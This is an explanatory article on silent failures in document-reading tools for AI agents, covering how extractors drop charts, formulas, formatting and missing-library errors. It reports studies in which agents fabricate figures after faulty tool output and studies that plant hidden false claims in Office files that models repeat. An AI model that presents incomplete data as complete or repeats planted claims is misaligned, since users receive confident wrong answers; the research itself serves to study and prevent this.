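# Silent failure in document-reading tools for AI agents

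## What is a silent failure in a document-reading tool?

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools and reads their results in a loop until it gives an answer. Agents usually read slide decks, spreadsheets and PDFs through an extractor, a program or library that turns a document file into text. Extractors leave things out, and sometimes they break. A silent failure is a tool call that appears to succeed but returns an incomplete, empty or wrong result, with no sign of the problem. The agent may then answer as if it had read the whole file.

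Text extractors were already failing silently before agents began using them. In *Methods for Evaluating Text Extraction Toolkits*, Allison and Herceg studied Apache Tika, a popular open-source extractor, for the US research organisation MITRE. They noted that a failing extractor turns sound electronic text into garbled text or nothing, and that academia and industry lacked ways to check for this. People using a search engine won't find a document whose text was lost this way, and an agent that reads the document may give a wrong answer.

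### How a file reaches the model

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, describes tool use as a contract between the model and the application around it. That surrounding code is the harness. With a slide deck, one round of the loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the user's question, along with a description of each tool and the inputs it takes.
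2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as the path of the deck.
3. The harness runs the tool.
4. The harness puts the output into a tool result and sends it back with the rest of the conversation.
5. The model requests another tool, which starts a new round from step 3, or writes its answer.

The model receives the tool description in step 1 and the tool result in step 4, but it never runs the extractor or receives its code. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the result's content can be a plain string or a list of blocks that can hold text, images or documents. The content is optional, so an empty result is valid. The harness can also set a separate, optional error flag when a tool has failed.

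The model sees only what the tool returns, not the file itself. Suppose an extractor reads nine pages of a ten-page PDF, writes a warning about the tenth to a log on the server, and returns the nine pages. The model never sees the warning. Similarly, even a model that is very good at reading charts can see a chart only if a tool returns it as an image. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) makes the general point that an agent's answer can only be as good as the tool results it reads.

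### What the files contain

A .pptx or .xlsx file is a package of smaller files. The National Archives' *Microsoft Powerpoint for Windows*, an entry in the British archive's register of file formats, describes the PowerPoint format since 2007 as a compressed zip archive. Anyone can rename such a file to .zip and look inside. In a .pptx file, each slide is stored as XML, a text format that labels every item with tags, and the pictures are in a separate media folder. If a slide has a photograph, its XML contains a reference to the photograph and its position, but doesn't include what the photograph shows unless someone has typed a description.

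Workbooks are built the same way. The Library of Congress' *XLSX Transitional (Office Open XML), ISO 29500* describes one XML file per worksheet, with embedded graphics as additional parts of the package. Even ordinary text may be stored outside the worksheet file, in a shared list of strings, with the cell holding only a reference to an entry. A formula cell can store both the formula and its last computed value. Spreadsheet programs usually store that value to avoid recalculating everything at once, but a program can write a formula without calculating it, and the file is still valid.

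A PDF page is a set of instructions for drawing marks at fixed positions. *Extract Text from a PDF*, the guide to the widely used Python extractor pypdf, shows how little of a text's structure this preserves. The word "test" can appear in the file as "te" and "st" with a spacing adjustment between them. The page doesn't identify tables or headings, so an extractor has to guess at them from the layout.

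Some PDFs contain no characters to extract. A PDF's machine-readable characters are called its text layer. A PDF exported from a word processor has one, but a scan consists of page images and may not. Many scanners add a text layer by running optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of letters into characters, and placing the result behind the image. According to the pypdf guide, a page with only an image may yield text that is "minimal or visually empty". The pypdf library does no OCR, and its maintainers have ruled out adding it.

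### An invented example: the deck and the workbook

The following case is invented. A user gives an agent a 12-slide deck and a workbook and asks which region grew most.

The answer appears only on slide 7, in a bar chart pasted in as a picture under the title "Growth by region". The bars show 21% for the South, 9% for the East, 6% for the North and 4% for the West. Slide 8 has a line of text describing the West as the largest market. The workbook lists this year's sales by region, with a column of formulas for the totals. A reporting program wrote the workbook and nobody has opened it in Excel since, so no software has ever calculated those totals. The workbook also has no figures for last year, so nobody could calculate growth from it.

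MarkItDown, an open-source converter from Microsoft, is one of the tools an agent might use here. In the layout that MarkItDown's *Office documents* sets out, slides 7 and 8 would come out roughly as follows:

```
<!-- Slide number: 7 -->
# Growth by region

![Picture 3](Picture3.jpg)

<!-- Slide number: 8 -->
# Outlook

West remains our largest market.
```

The line with "Picture 3" is a placeholder that marks where an image was. The extracted text leaves out the four percentages. MarkItDown can turn a chart into a table when the PowerPoint file contains the chart's data, but a pasted picture doesn't include that data. MarkItDown can also use a language model to caption images, but that option is not switched on in this example.

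The workbook comes back looking tidier:

```
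## Sales

| Region | Hardware | Services | Total |
|--------|----------|----------|-------|
| North  | 410      | 230      | NaN   |
| South  | 280      | 190      | NaN   |
| East   | 350      | 260      | NaN   |
| West   | 620      | 340      | NaN   |
```

MarkItDown reads workbooks through pandas, a data-analysis library that writes NaN ("not a number") for a missing value. This part of the example resembles a real case. In *Formulas are becoming blank*, Isabaev told the developers of openpyxl, a Python library for Excel files, that pandas read the formulas correctly in an original workbook but returned NaN after openpyxl saved a changed copy.

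The openpyxl library gives a different result for the same cells. According to its *Simple usage*, it returns the formula by default, so the agent would get "=SUM(B2:C2)". With the data_only setting, it returns the value stored the last time Excel read the sheet. The calculated cells here have no stored value, so they would probably come back as None while the ordinary cells come back normally, as a user described in *Opened file as data_only and calculated values are None*. A MarkItDown contributor, martian7777, has proposed printing empty cells as blanks instead of NaN. That would make tables cleaner, but it would also remove the only thing in this table that looks odd.

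Neither tool call has produced an error. The agent now has four region names, a sentence saying the West is the largest, and enough numbers to add up the totals itself. The West's total is 960, well ahead of the others. The agent could easily conclude that "the West grew most", which is wrong. That answer would be a fabrication, meaning one that asserts a specific wrong or unsupported value as fact. An honest failure would be an answer saying that the agent could not obtain the growth figures.

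### Silent and explicit failure

An explicit failure is a tool call that reports an error. If the extractor had detected that the deck was damaged and reported it with the error flag set, the agent would at least have known it had not read the slides.

The distinction goes back at least to *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024). They observed that bad input from a model often produces an error message, whereas most failures of the tool itself are silent. They split the model's job after a failure into noticing it, working out which tool caused it, and choosing what to do next. An explicit error signal can settle all three at once, but without one, even noticing the failure is hard.

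Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, define a silent failure more fully, using three conditions: the call appears to succeed, the information is insufficient for the intended task, and nobody has adequately disclosed the limitation to the agent or user downstream. In their example, a database interface returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent reports them as "the records". They audited 15 biology tools and confirmed 91 silent failures by hand. Of these, 52 arose in the databases' own interfaces and 25 in the wrappers, the thin layers of code that turn those interfaces into tools for an agent. Only a few came from the agent misreading a good result. The audit did not cover document readers, but an extractor, like these interfaces and wrappers, sits between the source and the model.

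The placeholder on slide 7 shows that a picture was there, but "Picture 3" could as easily be a company logo, and nothing in the placeholder indicates that the picture holds the only growth figures in the deck. It is better to treat the placeholder as a clue than as a report of failure, since a careful agent could follow it up but a hurried one has no particular reason to.

Whether a result counts as a failure also depends on the question. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) defines V_q(z) as 1 if a tool's output z contains valid and usable data for a question q, and 0 otherwise. For the question about growth, the extracted text of slide 8 gives V = 0, but the same text would give V = 1 if the user had asked which market is the largest, because it contains that answer. The extractor runs without the question, so it cannot determine whether its output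 is enough to answer it, but it could still list what it left out.

### Four ways to fail

A silent failure can produce empty output. If the user had printed the deck, scanned it without OCR and sent the PDF, an extractor like pypdf would return little or nothing for all 12 pages. An empty result could mean either that the document contains nothing or that the tool could not read it. Sethi and colleagues include this case in their tests, with a tool that reports success but returns no data, only a message that the query ran and found no rows. One mistake they look for is a model treating missing data as zero or "none".

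The deck produced partial output. In the biology audit, missing data or fields were the most frequent type of issue, with 38 occurrences. Partial output is harmful because it looks complete. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) broke tools on purpose and recorded what agents did next. In one run, a truncated read returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the right figure was 48,750. They call this silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data on first contact, without retrying or flagging it, and bases its answer on it. Their tools were files, databases and web requests, so extending the finding to slides and PDFs is an inference, though a small one.

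When a tool's output is wrong but complete, counting pages or rows won't reveal the error. Sun and colleagues built a simple example, a calculator that returned a number with a digit changed or the sign flipped. In a scanned document, OCR can misread a character and store the mistake in the text layer, and pypdf will extract it without being able to detect it. A workbook can store a total that was calculated before a program changed the inputs.

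The last case is an error string, an error message returned as ordinary text in place of the document's content. Suppose the workbook reader is written to catch a crash and return "Error: could not read sales.xlsx". Anthropic's software kit for tools turns a returned string into a single text block, so this message arrives in the same form as a spreadsheet's contents.

An error string is a borderline case between silent and explicit failure. A model can recognize it as an error message, but code that checks only the error flag will miss it. The model may miss it too if the harness joins the text of a dozen files into one long result. The closest case in the tests by Sethi and colleagues is a tool that reports success but returns "[REDACTED]" in place of the value. That fault produced more dishonest answers than any other they tried, while errors reported in the tool's status field produced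 almost none.

### What a person would see

A person who opened the two files would see the chart on slide 7, and Excel would normally fill in the totals when it opened the workbook. Even when something is missing, a person tends to notice, because a picture that failed to load leaves a blank frame, and a scanned page visibly contains writing even if a search finds no words. Extracted text has no visible gap where content is missing. In the output above, slide 8 follows slide 7 with one short line between them. If the deck were exported to PDF and read with pypdf, even that line would be missing, since pypdf returns text and leaves no placeholder for a picture.

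An agent can often view the page too, but this tends to be a separate step. *PPTX creation, editing, and analysis*, a copy of Anthropic's slides skill in the skills.sh directory, lists MarkItDown for reading a deck's content and a separate script for producing a visual grid of the slides. An agent that runs only MarkItDown, and gets back clean text with a heading for each slide, has little to prompt it to run the script.

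Singh and colleagues describe silent amplification, in which a fairly harmless limit in a tool becomes a more serious error once the agent treats partial output as complete evidence. In the example, the extractor skips pictures, as designed, but the user receives one confident sentence about the West and would have to open slide 7 to find out that it is wrong.

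## What do text extractors leave out of slides, spreadsheets and PDFs?

In the invented deck, the extractor lost a picture. Extractors also lose ordinary text and numbers, and the layout and formatting that readers need to interpret them. The losses vary by file format and library, and library documentation rarely covers them, so researchers have had to find them by testing.

In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) tested ten widely used extractors, including MarkItDown, openpyxl, pandas, Apache Tika and docling. Li put a unique marker string in each part of a test file that can hold text, ran the extractors, and searched their output for the markers. Li then compared the results with what a person sees in the default view of Word, Excel or PowerPoint. The extracted text differed from that view in 31 places. In 12 of them, at least one extractor dropped text that a person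 can see. Eight of these were in Word files, three in Excel and one in PowerPoint.

In the other 19 places, an extractor returned text that isn't visible on the page, such as hidden passages in Word or text in shapes beyond the edge of a slide. In *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted false claims where Office doesn't display them. Four commercial model interfaces repeated the claims as fact in 48% to 76% of trials.

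### Slides

Extractors dropped only one kind of visible text from PowerPoint files, the text in items that PowerPoint saves in two versions. PowerPoint displays the version for newer programs, which every extractor except Tika skipped, and keeps the other as a fallback for older programs.

Li used each library's default text-extraction interface. Coding agents often write their own scripts instead, and a short script can miss more. For example, when an author groups several text boxes, python-pptx, a common Python library for PowerPoint files, presents the group as a single shape with its own list of shapes inside. A script that loops over the slide's shapes and prints each one's text will skip everything in the group unless it also looks inside groups.

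Text extractors can miss the words in SmartArt, PowerPoint's built-in format for process diagrams and organisation charts. PowerPoint stores these words in a separate file within the .pptx package, and the slide's XML only refers to that file. The python-pptx library has no functions for SmartArt, so a script that relies on the library will lose the diagram's text, even though it is stored as ordinary characters.

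Speaker notes are also stored in separate files. Li found notes with text in 71% of 312 real presentations. MarkItDown returns them, but a script that only reads the shapes on each slide misses them. If the presenter in the invented example had typed "South up 21%" in the notes to slide 7, an agent using MarkItDown could have answered the question without seeing the chart.

Even when an extractor returns all the text, the order may be wrong. A PowerPoint file gives each text box a position on the slide but doesn't specify a reading order, so the extractor has to choose one. Li tested five extractors on a slide with four boxes in two rows, which a person would read as A, B, C, D. The right-hand box in each row was slightly higher than the left-hand one. MarkItDown and unstructured, another open-source converter, sort strictly by height and returned B, A, D, C. Tika and python-pptx follow the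 order in the file and returned C, A, D, B. Only docling returned A, B, C, D.

Sorting text by height can change the meaning of a slide. Suppose the top row has the labels "Plan" and "Actual", with 40 and 31 below them, and someone has dragged "Actual" up slightly. A strict sort by height gives "Actual, Plan, 40, 31", which makes 40 look like the actual result. No text is missing, so a check that only compares the amount of text with the original would miss the error.

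Li also built a slide that reads "Contractor indemnifies Client" on screen but that many extractors output as "Client indemnifies Contractor". Li tested it on four chat assistants and four coding agents, with ten trials each. The chat assistants reported the reversed obligation without mentioning any discrepancy in 35 of 40 trials. The coding agents, which can choose how to inspect a file, did so in 5 of 40. Li deliberately arranged the text boxes to cause the reversal, so these rates don't indicate how often text from ordinary slides comes out in a misleading order.

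### Spreadsheets

The formulas in the invented workbook had no stored results. An agent can cause the same problem by editing a workbook with openpyxl. In Isabaev's case, pandas could no longer read the results on one sheet after openpyxl was used to change two cells on another. An agent that fills in a template with openpyxl, saves it and reads back the totals should expect them to be missing. The user who reported None values in *Opened file as data_only and calculated values are None* had followed those steps. To get the totals, the agent has to run a program that can calculate them, such as LibreOffice, if one is installed.

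An out-of-date result is harder to notice than a missing one. With the data_only setting, openpyxl returns a cell's stored result without checking it against the formula. Liu and colleagues built a workbook in which Excel recalculates a cell and shows 57,299, while the file still stores 92,874. All eight spreadsheet tools they tested returned the old result. The researchers planted this mismatch, but a program that changes the inputs without updating the stored results would create the same problem by accident.

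A cell can also display a different number from the one it stores. Many financial spreadsheets use a number format that displays values in thousands, so a cell containing 1,000,000 shows $1,000. Of the seven spreadsheet extractors that Li tested, only Tika applied the format, and the other six returned 1,000,000. The stored number is correct, but such sheets often have a heading like "in thousands", and a model that multiplies the stored number by a thousand because of the heading could report a billion.

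In a sample of 917 real spreadsheets, 7% had a displayed value that differed materially from the stored one. When Li gave the same eight assistants and agents a budget file with this mismatch, they reported the stored figure without comment in 70 of 80 trials.

Tools also differ in whether they return hidden sheets. Of the eight tools that Liu and colleagues tested, six returned the contents of hidden sheets, while LibreOffice and docling left them out. All eight returned hidden columns. Either approach can mislead an agent. A hidden sheet might contain the figures behind a visible total, which the agent needs, or it might contain an abandoned forecast. The broader converters return hidden content without preserving its role in the workbook, so the model may not be able to tell that a sheet was hidden. Li found hidden sheets in 6% of real spreadsheets.

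Spreadsheets with merged cells lose structure when they are converted to plain tables. Excel keeps the value of a merged block in its top-left cell and normally leaves the rest empty. If the heading "2025" spans four quarterly columns, the plain table has "2025" above the first quarter and blanks above the other three. With two years side by side, the model has to infer which year each column belongs to. Several extractors also drop sheet names, which matters if the sheets are called "2024" and "2025" and otherwise look alike.

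A tool or harness often has to cut off a long spreadsheet, because an Excel worksheet can have more than a million rows, far more than a model can take in at once. *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Databricks, used an agent whose tool results were cut off at 25,000 characters, which would be the first 500 rows of a sheet at 50 characters a row. Such a cut is silent unless the tool adds a note about it, and Kaynar and colleagues showed what can follow when they gave an agent half a table.

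### PDFs

For *TreasuryQA Bench*, Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) put 1,435 scanned volumes of US Treasury records in a replica of the file-storage service Dropbox and gave ten agents the tools that Dropbox provides for AI systems. The volumes were PDFs with no text layer. When an agent requests the text of a scan of 5 MB or less, Dropbox's file-reading tool fails silently, returning an empty result. It explicitly refuses requests for larger files.

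Dropbox's search tool has a related gap. It searches file names and file text, so it can find a scan only by its name. An agent that searches for a phrase and gets no results could wrongly conclude that the phrase isn't in the archive. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because the agents were told that the files were scans and directed to an OCR service.

Even with OCR, many attempts failed. The best agent in the test, Claude Opus 5.5, answered correctly in 64.8% of attempts. About three quarters of all failed attempts gave a wrong number, and most of the rest gave none. Misread digits were the most common cause, at 36% of failures. They affected 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones. In one table a faint 8 looked like a 6, and 16 of 30 attempts gave $6,679,296,407.45 instead of $6,679,298,407.45. The agents could have caught this error by adding up the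 balances.

The authors work for Veris AI, which built the Dropbox replica. They released the benchmark with Reducto, whose OCR service the agents used. Some agents also looked at images of the pages, so not every misread digit came from the OCR.

PDFs that do contain text can lose their structure. A page in two columns is a typical case. An extractor that reads straight across the page will join lines that don't belong together. Here is an invented example, with the page first and the extracted text below it:

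```
Staff may not            Visitors may
use the side door.       park overnight.

Staff may not Visitors may use the side door. park overnight.
```

The resulting text is garbled, but it contains a fluent phrase that was never in the document, "Visitors may use the side door". A model interpreting the text could easily pick it out.

An extractor that separates the values in a PDF table only with spaces also drops blank cells, so everything to the right of a blank appears to move one column to the left. Suppose the invented workbook were a PDF with no hardware figure for the East. The row "East, blank, 260" would become "East 260", and the services figure would look like hardware sales.

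Opsahl-Ong and colleagues measured how much such errors affect agents. Their benchmark has 133 questions about the US Treasury Bulletin, a collection of 89,000 pages going back to 1939. Issues from before 1996 are scans, and the researchers removed any text layers. They ran each agent on the original PDFs, with PDF and OCR tools installed, and again on text that a Databricks parser had prepared.

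| Model | Correct with original PDFs | Correct with parsed text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 18.1% | 29.3% |

For agents using the original PDFs, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues report a "40–50% failure rate attributable to parsing errors", such as misread numbers, corrupted text and misaligned tables. Their table suggests that this means 40–50% of the failures rather than 40–50% of all questions. Claude Opus 4.6 got 52% of the questions wrong, so if parsing errors had caused failures on 40–50% of all questions, they would explain nearly all of its mistakes. But giving it better parsed text raised its score by only 6 points. That text still had errors, including shifted rows and lost footnotes, so perfect text would probably help more.

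Databricks has an interest in these results because it sells the parser. In a separate comparison, an agent using three models averaged 50.4% with the Databricks parser, 38.4% with docling and 31.1% with a commercial parser from unstructured.io. The 7-point gap between the other two parsers is more convincing evidence that the choice of parser matters, since Databricks sells neither.

These results are from March 2026, and parsers still differ. In *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from November, the ten best systems scored between 81.4 and 94.6 out of 100 on tables. A product of LlamaIndex, the authors' employer, scored highest.

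### Word documents and lost formatting

Word files had the most kinds of dropped text in Li's test. The Python library python-docx and the converter unstructured each missed six kinds, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. Word stores headers, footers and footnotes in separate files inside the .docx file, so an extractor that reads only the main body misses them. Of 1,000 real Word documents, 56% had text in a footer and 13% had footnotes.

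Footers often contain only page numbers, but they can contain warnings. Li made an equipment manual with the maximum safe pressure, 80 psi, in its footer. In 46 of 80 trials, chat assistants and coding agents left out the limit and did not report a problem. The chat assistants were asked only for a summary, so some may have received the limit but left it out.

Text extractors can also mishandle tracked changes in Word documents, where the file keeps both the old wording and the new. In *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) examined 28 tracked changes. Plain text extraction lost the value in 16 cases and returned only the outdated value in 3.

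Researchers at Amazon focused mainly on formatting. An author may put a crucial requirement in red or highlight it, and an extractor can return every word but drop the color or highlighting. The researchers scanned about 6,460 real policy documents and found deliberate red text or highlighting in 32.8% of them. In 10.3%, the marking was on a sentence that stated an obligation.

To test the effect on answers, the researchers selected documents in which the author had marked at least one requirement in this way and left at least three unmarked. They converted each document with several parsers, gave the text to Claude Opus 4.6, and asked it to list every requirement the author had singled out for special attention. The main comparison covered 76 documents. The correct answers came from the formatting recorded in the Word files, and a fixed text-matching rule scored the responses, so the results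 didn't depend on a person's or another model's judgement.

The main score was F1, which combines precision (the share of listed requirements that are correct) with recall (the share of marked requirements that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of unmarked requirements that the model wrongly listed as marked.

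| Parser | F1 | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' parser | 0.690 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| docx2python | 0.586 | 0.797 | 0.010 |
| docling | 0.150 | 0.196 | 0.043 |
| Plain text | 0.075 | 0.437 | 0.005 |

The model found about 59% of the marked requirements with Zhao and colleagues' parser, 12% with docling and 4% with plain text. Docling also led to about four times as many false positives as their parser. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model will guess when the marking is missing from its input. The plain-text result complicates this conclusion, because plain text had the lowest false-positive rate. Without the formatting, the model sometimes named the wrong requirements and sometimes named very few. A user couldn't tell from either kind of answer that the formatting was missing.

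The researchers then removed one type of formatting at a time from their own parser's output. Removing highlighting lowered the average F1 per document by 0.302, and removing colour lowered it by 0.262. Removing bold, italics, strikethrough or monospaced type made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that bold is too common to signal anything special. But the answer key counted only red text and highlighting as marks, so removing bold was unlikely to change the score much. The test confirms that colour and highlighting caused the difference on this task, but other formatting could matter a great deal for a different question, such as one about a price that has been struck out.

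The wording of the requirements only weakly indicated which ones were marked. A classifier trained to identify marked requirements from their text alone scored 0.664, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The authors built the winning parser, and the task suits its strengths. But docx2python, an existing open-source library that keeps character formatting, also did far better than docling, so the case for preserving formatting doesn't depend on the authors' parser. The evidence is weaker for one of their additions, labels such as "critical warning" that explain what a marking means. These raised F1 by a further 0.085, which only just reached statistical significance.

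Text extractors also drop formatting from PDFs. In a test with 126 formatted passages, plain text extraction found the words of 107 but didn't preserve the formatting of any. The study didn't cover spreadsheets or slides, but a status column that uses only red and green cells would presumably lose its meaning in the same way.

Using a different model did not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none scored above 0.075 with plain text. Liu and colleagues gave their altered Office files to three Claude models of different strengths, all using the same extraction software, and the same 16 of 21 alterations misled each model.

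The models in the formatting study had to answer from the text they received, but an agent can open the file again with another tool if it has reason to suspect that something is missing. How well this works seems to vary. Across all five of Li's attacks, the coding agent Claude Code gave a misleading answer in 24% of trials, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex did so in 82%.

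## What happens when a required library or program is missing?

The extractors in the previous section worked as designed, but an extractor can also lack a library or program it needs. Many document tools leave some libraries, called optional dependencies, out of their standard installation and let users add them. For example, the shortest command for installing MarkItDown, `pip install markitdown`, leaves out the PowerPoint and Excel libraries, so the converter can't read the invented deck or the workbook. Whether the agent learns this depends on how the developers of the tool and the harness handled missing libraries.

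### Why some libraries are optional

MarkItDown used to install all its dependencies at once. gagb (2024) opened a discussion about changing that in *optional dependencies*, a thread on the project's GitHub page. One user reported that a fresh installation came to 34 packages and that many people lack the system privileges to install so many. Another got a security alert about a package for YouTube transcripts immediately after adding MarkItDown to a project, and noted that every extra megabyte in a container can add to the cost of running it. A maintainer agreed and said the issue kept them up at night.

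Version 0.1.0 sorted the libraries into groups called extras, which Microsoft's *Releases* lists as a breaking change. The old command still works, but it now installs only a core that reads plain text, HTML, CSV files and a few other simple formats. A setup script from before the change can therefore run without an error and produce a MarkItDown that reads no PDFs or Office files. MarkItDown's installation guide gives these extras for documents:

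| Extra | Files it adds | Main libraries |
|---|---|---|
| pptx | PowerPoint | python-pptx |
| docx | Word | mammoth, lxml |
| xlsx | Excel | pandas, openpyxl |
| xls | Older Excel | pandas, xlrd |
| pdf | PDF | pdfminer.six, pdfplumber |

MarkItDown also has an extra called "all", but it doesn't include the separate OCR plugin, as K Dense's *markitdown skill* warns. The "all" extra for all2md, another converter, is incomplete too. According to all2md's *Installation Guide*, it installs the Python code that connects to Tesseract, a common OCR program, but users have to install Tesseract themselves. The guide also offers a second OCR engine that needs no separate program, but "all" leaves it out because it brings in PyTorch, a very large machine-learning library.

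Developers may also leave a program out because of its licence. Poppler, a widely used set of PDF programs, uses the GNU General Public License, and some developers would rather not bundle software with that licence's conditions on sharing source code.

Agents often run their tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that typically starts with a fixed list of packages. An extractor may work on a developer's laptop only because an unrelated program installed poppler or pandas, and then fail on the first PDF in the sandbox. MarkItDown's official container image has all the extras, but the installation guide also shows how to build a smaller image with only the PDF extra. An agent in the smaller container could read a PDF export of the invented deck but not the deck itself.

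Automated tests may not catch the problem. The Rust document converter mdkit skips its real PDF extraction tests by default so that they won't fail on machines without the PDF library. The remaining tests can pass on a machine that can't read PDFs.

One participant in the MarkItDown discussion suggested installing missing dependencies when they are first needed. Another replied that such side effects are "highly discouraged". Installation would also fail in any sandbox without internet access.

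### Five outcomes of one missing library

Suppose that a sandbox lacks the library a tool needs for PDFs, and a user asks the agent about a PDF. The same gap can reach the agent in five ways:

| What the software does | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| Leaves out the PDF tool at start-up | A list of tools with no PDF reader in it |
| Raises an exception during the call | An error, if the harness passes it on |
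| Catches the exception and returns its message | An error string in place of the document's text |
| Switches to a weaker extractor | Poorer text that looks normal |
| Skips an optional check that needs the library | Text that nobody has checked |

The first two differ mainly in when the program tries to load the library. If a Python tool imports it at the top of its file, the whole file fails to load. The harness may then stop, which somebody will notice, or carry on without the tool. When one of MarkItDown's third-party plugins fails to load, MarkItDown issues a Python warning, which normally goes to the program's error output, and continues with the converters it has. If that plugin provided OCR, scans would come back empty, and the warning would not appear in the extracted text.

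For its own optional libraries, MarkItDown stores the import error and raises it only when a file needs the library. In simplified form, the pattern looks like this:

```python
missing = None
try:
    import pdfminer
except ImportError as error:
    missing = error        # the program carries on

def read_pdf(path):
    if missing:
        raise missing      # the problem surfaces here
    ...
```

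This lets someone without the PDF library keep converting spreadsheets, but nobody finds out the library is missing until the first PDF arrives, perhaps in the middle of an agent's task.

An exception stops the call, and the code around the extractor determines what the model receives. A harness can mark the result with an error flag, or a wrapper can catch the exception and return an error string.

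Code that handles many files often catches exceptions too, so that one bad file doesn't stop the rest. Pozo Ramos's tutorial *Python MarkItDown* gives a script that converts a whole folder. When a file fails, the script prints the error and moves on, leaving nothing in the output folder for that file. An agent running the script can read the error, but one that only searches the output folder later won't see it. An older version of LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, has a loader for folders of PDFs with a silent_errors setting. When the setting is on, the loader logs each failure and skips the file.

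### How MarkItDown tries its converters

MarkItDown has a separate converter for each kind of file. Its MarkItDown source code handles a file in five steps:

1. It guesses the file's type from its name and contents.
2. It goes through the converters in order of priority, with specific ones such as PDF ahead of general ones such as plain text, and checks whether each accepts the file.
3. It runs each converter that accepts the file. If the converter raises an exception, MarkItDown records the failure and tries the next one.
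4. As soon as a converter returns a result, MarkItDown returns that text and discards any failures it has recorded.
5. If every attempt fails, it raises a FileConversionException that lists them. If no converter accepted the file, it raises an UnsupportedFormatException.

A missing library produces a MissingDependencyException in step 3. A comment in the MarkItDown source calls this "not necessarily a fatal error", because another converter may succeed. If the file is an ordinary PDF and the pdf extra isn't installed, no other converter should succeed, so the process ends at step 5. The final message names the PDF converter, states that the PDF libraries are missing, and gives the commands to install them. An agent with a command line and internet access could run those commands, and any other agent could at least pass them on to the user.

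Discarding earlier failures in step 4 often makes sense. For example, some reporting programs save an HTML table with an .xls extension. If the Excel converter fails because its library is missing, the HTML converter can probably still read the table correctly, and the user doesn't need to know about the first attempt.

Falling back to a second converter is riskier when that converter is weaker. A developer can connect MarkItDown to Azure Document Intelligence, a Microsoft cloud service with OCR, and MarkItDown will try it before its own PDF converter. If the service is down when the agent opens a scanned PDF, MarkItDown records the failure and tries its own converter, which has no OCR and returns little or no text. Empty text still counts as a result in step 4, so MarkItDown discards the record of the cloud failure and the agent gets a successful call with no text.

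Step 5 also causes a problem for developers who follow the documentation. The installation guide's sample program catches MissingDependencyException when it converts a PDF. In the source code, though, MarkItDown has already caught that exception in step 3 and raises FileConversionException instead, so the sample's handler would never run. MarkItDown's PDF guide has a similar sample with a second, general handler, which would report a missing library as a "Conversion error". To tell a missing library from a damaged file, a developer would have to look through the list of attempts inside the exception.

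People who maintain tools built on MarkItDown can confuse a missing dependency with an invalid file. Glama's *MarkItDown MCP Server* is the guide to a third-party server that offers MarkItDown to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models. Its troubleshooting section lists "PdfConverter threw MissingDependencyException" and "PptxConverter threw BadZipFile" together and attributes both to missing dependencies. But Python raises BadZipFile when a file isn't a valid zip archive, which a .pptx file has to be. The usual cause would be a damaged or mislabelled presentation, and installing more libraries wouldn't repair it. Microsoft's own MCP server should rarely have missing dependencies, since it installs the "all" extra automatically, according to MCP Directory's *MarkItDown MCP*.

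### Where MarkItDown gives no sign

MarkItDown doesn't show its clear message about a missing PDF library if the PDF is inside a zip archive. It converts the archive's files one at a time and puts each result under its own heading. If a file fails with a FileConversionException, the code ignores the exception and adds nothing to the output, not even the file's name.

Suppose a user uploads an archive with a text file, a CSV file and a PDF report, and MarkItDown has no pdf extra. The agent would get something like this:

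```
Content from the zip file `regions.zip`:

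## File: readme.txt

Regional results for the board meeting.

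## File: sales.csv

| Region | Hardware | Services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North | 410 | 230 |
| South | 280 | 190 |
```

Nothing here shows that the archive contained a third file. If all three had been PDFs, the call would still have succeeded, and the agent would have received only the first line. MarkItDown's *other formats* documentation does say that zip conversion "Skips unsupported formats silently", but a reader could easily take that to mean formats MarkItDown never reads, rather than a PDF it would read on another machine.

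MarkItDown's audio converter can also fail silently when a library is missing. It first collects details such as the title and artist, if the program ExifTool is available, and then transcribes the speech. If the transcription library is missing, the converter catches the MissingDependencyException, skips the transcript and returns whatever details it has. The agent therefore doesn't see the installation instructions that the same exception can provide for a PDF. If ExifTool is also missing, the converter returns an empty string as a successful result.

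### Fallbacks that nobody announces

A fallback is a second method that a tool uses when its first is unavailable or fails. *AI File to Text* describes one in a module for the website software Drupal. The module gives agents a function called file_to_text. If the server has poppler, the module reads PDFs with poppler's pdftohtml program. Otherwise it uses a library written entirely in PHP, the language Drupal runs on. pdftohtml is better than the PHP library at detecting tables, links and styles.

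The PHP library installs automatically, but poppler doesn't. In DDEV, a container-based environment for Drupal developers, someone has to add poppler to a configuration file by hand. Two copies of the same website could return different text for the same PDF table, and an agent can't tell which method produced the text unless the module adds a note. This kind of fallback may be harder to notice than an empty result because it returns text that is probably mostly right, except in places like tables with blank cells.

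MarkItDown's PDF converter also has fallbacks. According to the MarkItDown guide, it first looks for forms and tables with pdfplumber, then extracts plain text with the same library, and uses pdfminer.six if pdfplumber fails. If every method fails, it returns an empty string. A crash in both libraries would then look the same to the agent as an empty PDF.

Fallbacks are still useful. The weaker method may give the same answer to a question about a paragraph of ordinary prose, and not reading the file at all would be worse.

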